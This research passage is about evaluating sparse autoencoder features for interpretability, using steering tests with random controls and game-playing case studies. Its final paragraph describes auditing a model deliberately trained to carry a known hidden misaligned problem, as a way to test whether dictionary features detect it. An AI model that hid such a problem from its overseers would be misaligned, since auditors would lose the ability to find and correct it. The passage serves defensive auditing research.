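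Neither an accurate probe nor a clear description shows that the model uses a concept, so researchers also need causal tests with random controls. When Xiao and Wilson steered one language model towards chosen emotion labels, SAE directions worked better than the best control in all five training runs. In two tests of changing the sentiment of generated text, they couldn't reliably distinguish the effects of SAE directions from those of random ones. In Goofspiel, the SAE directions had less effect than the best random ones.

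A dictionary's main advantage over these checks is that it can reveal things nobody thought to look for. The study of the Diplomacy player is a good example to follow because the researchers used features to find new habits, then confirmed some of them with a plain text search.

Researchers can also create partial ground truth by training a model to have a known hidden problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a deliberately misaligned model, and AI agents that used the text descriptions investigated it better than agents with other tools. Researchers could score dictionaries similarly by checking whether any feature tracks the planted problem. A model may represent a recently planted problem more simply than one that developed over months of training, so success on such a test would be weaker evidence than failure.
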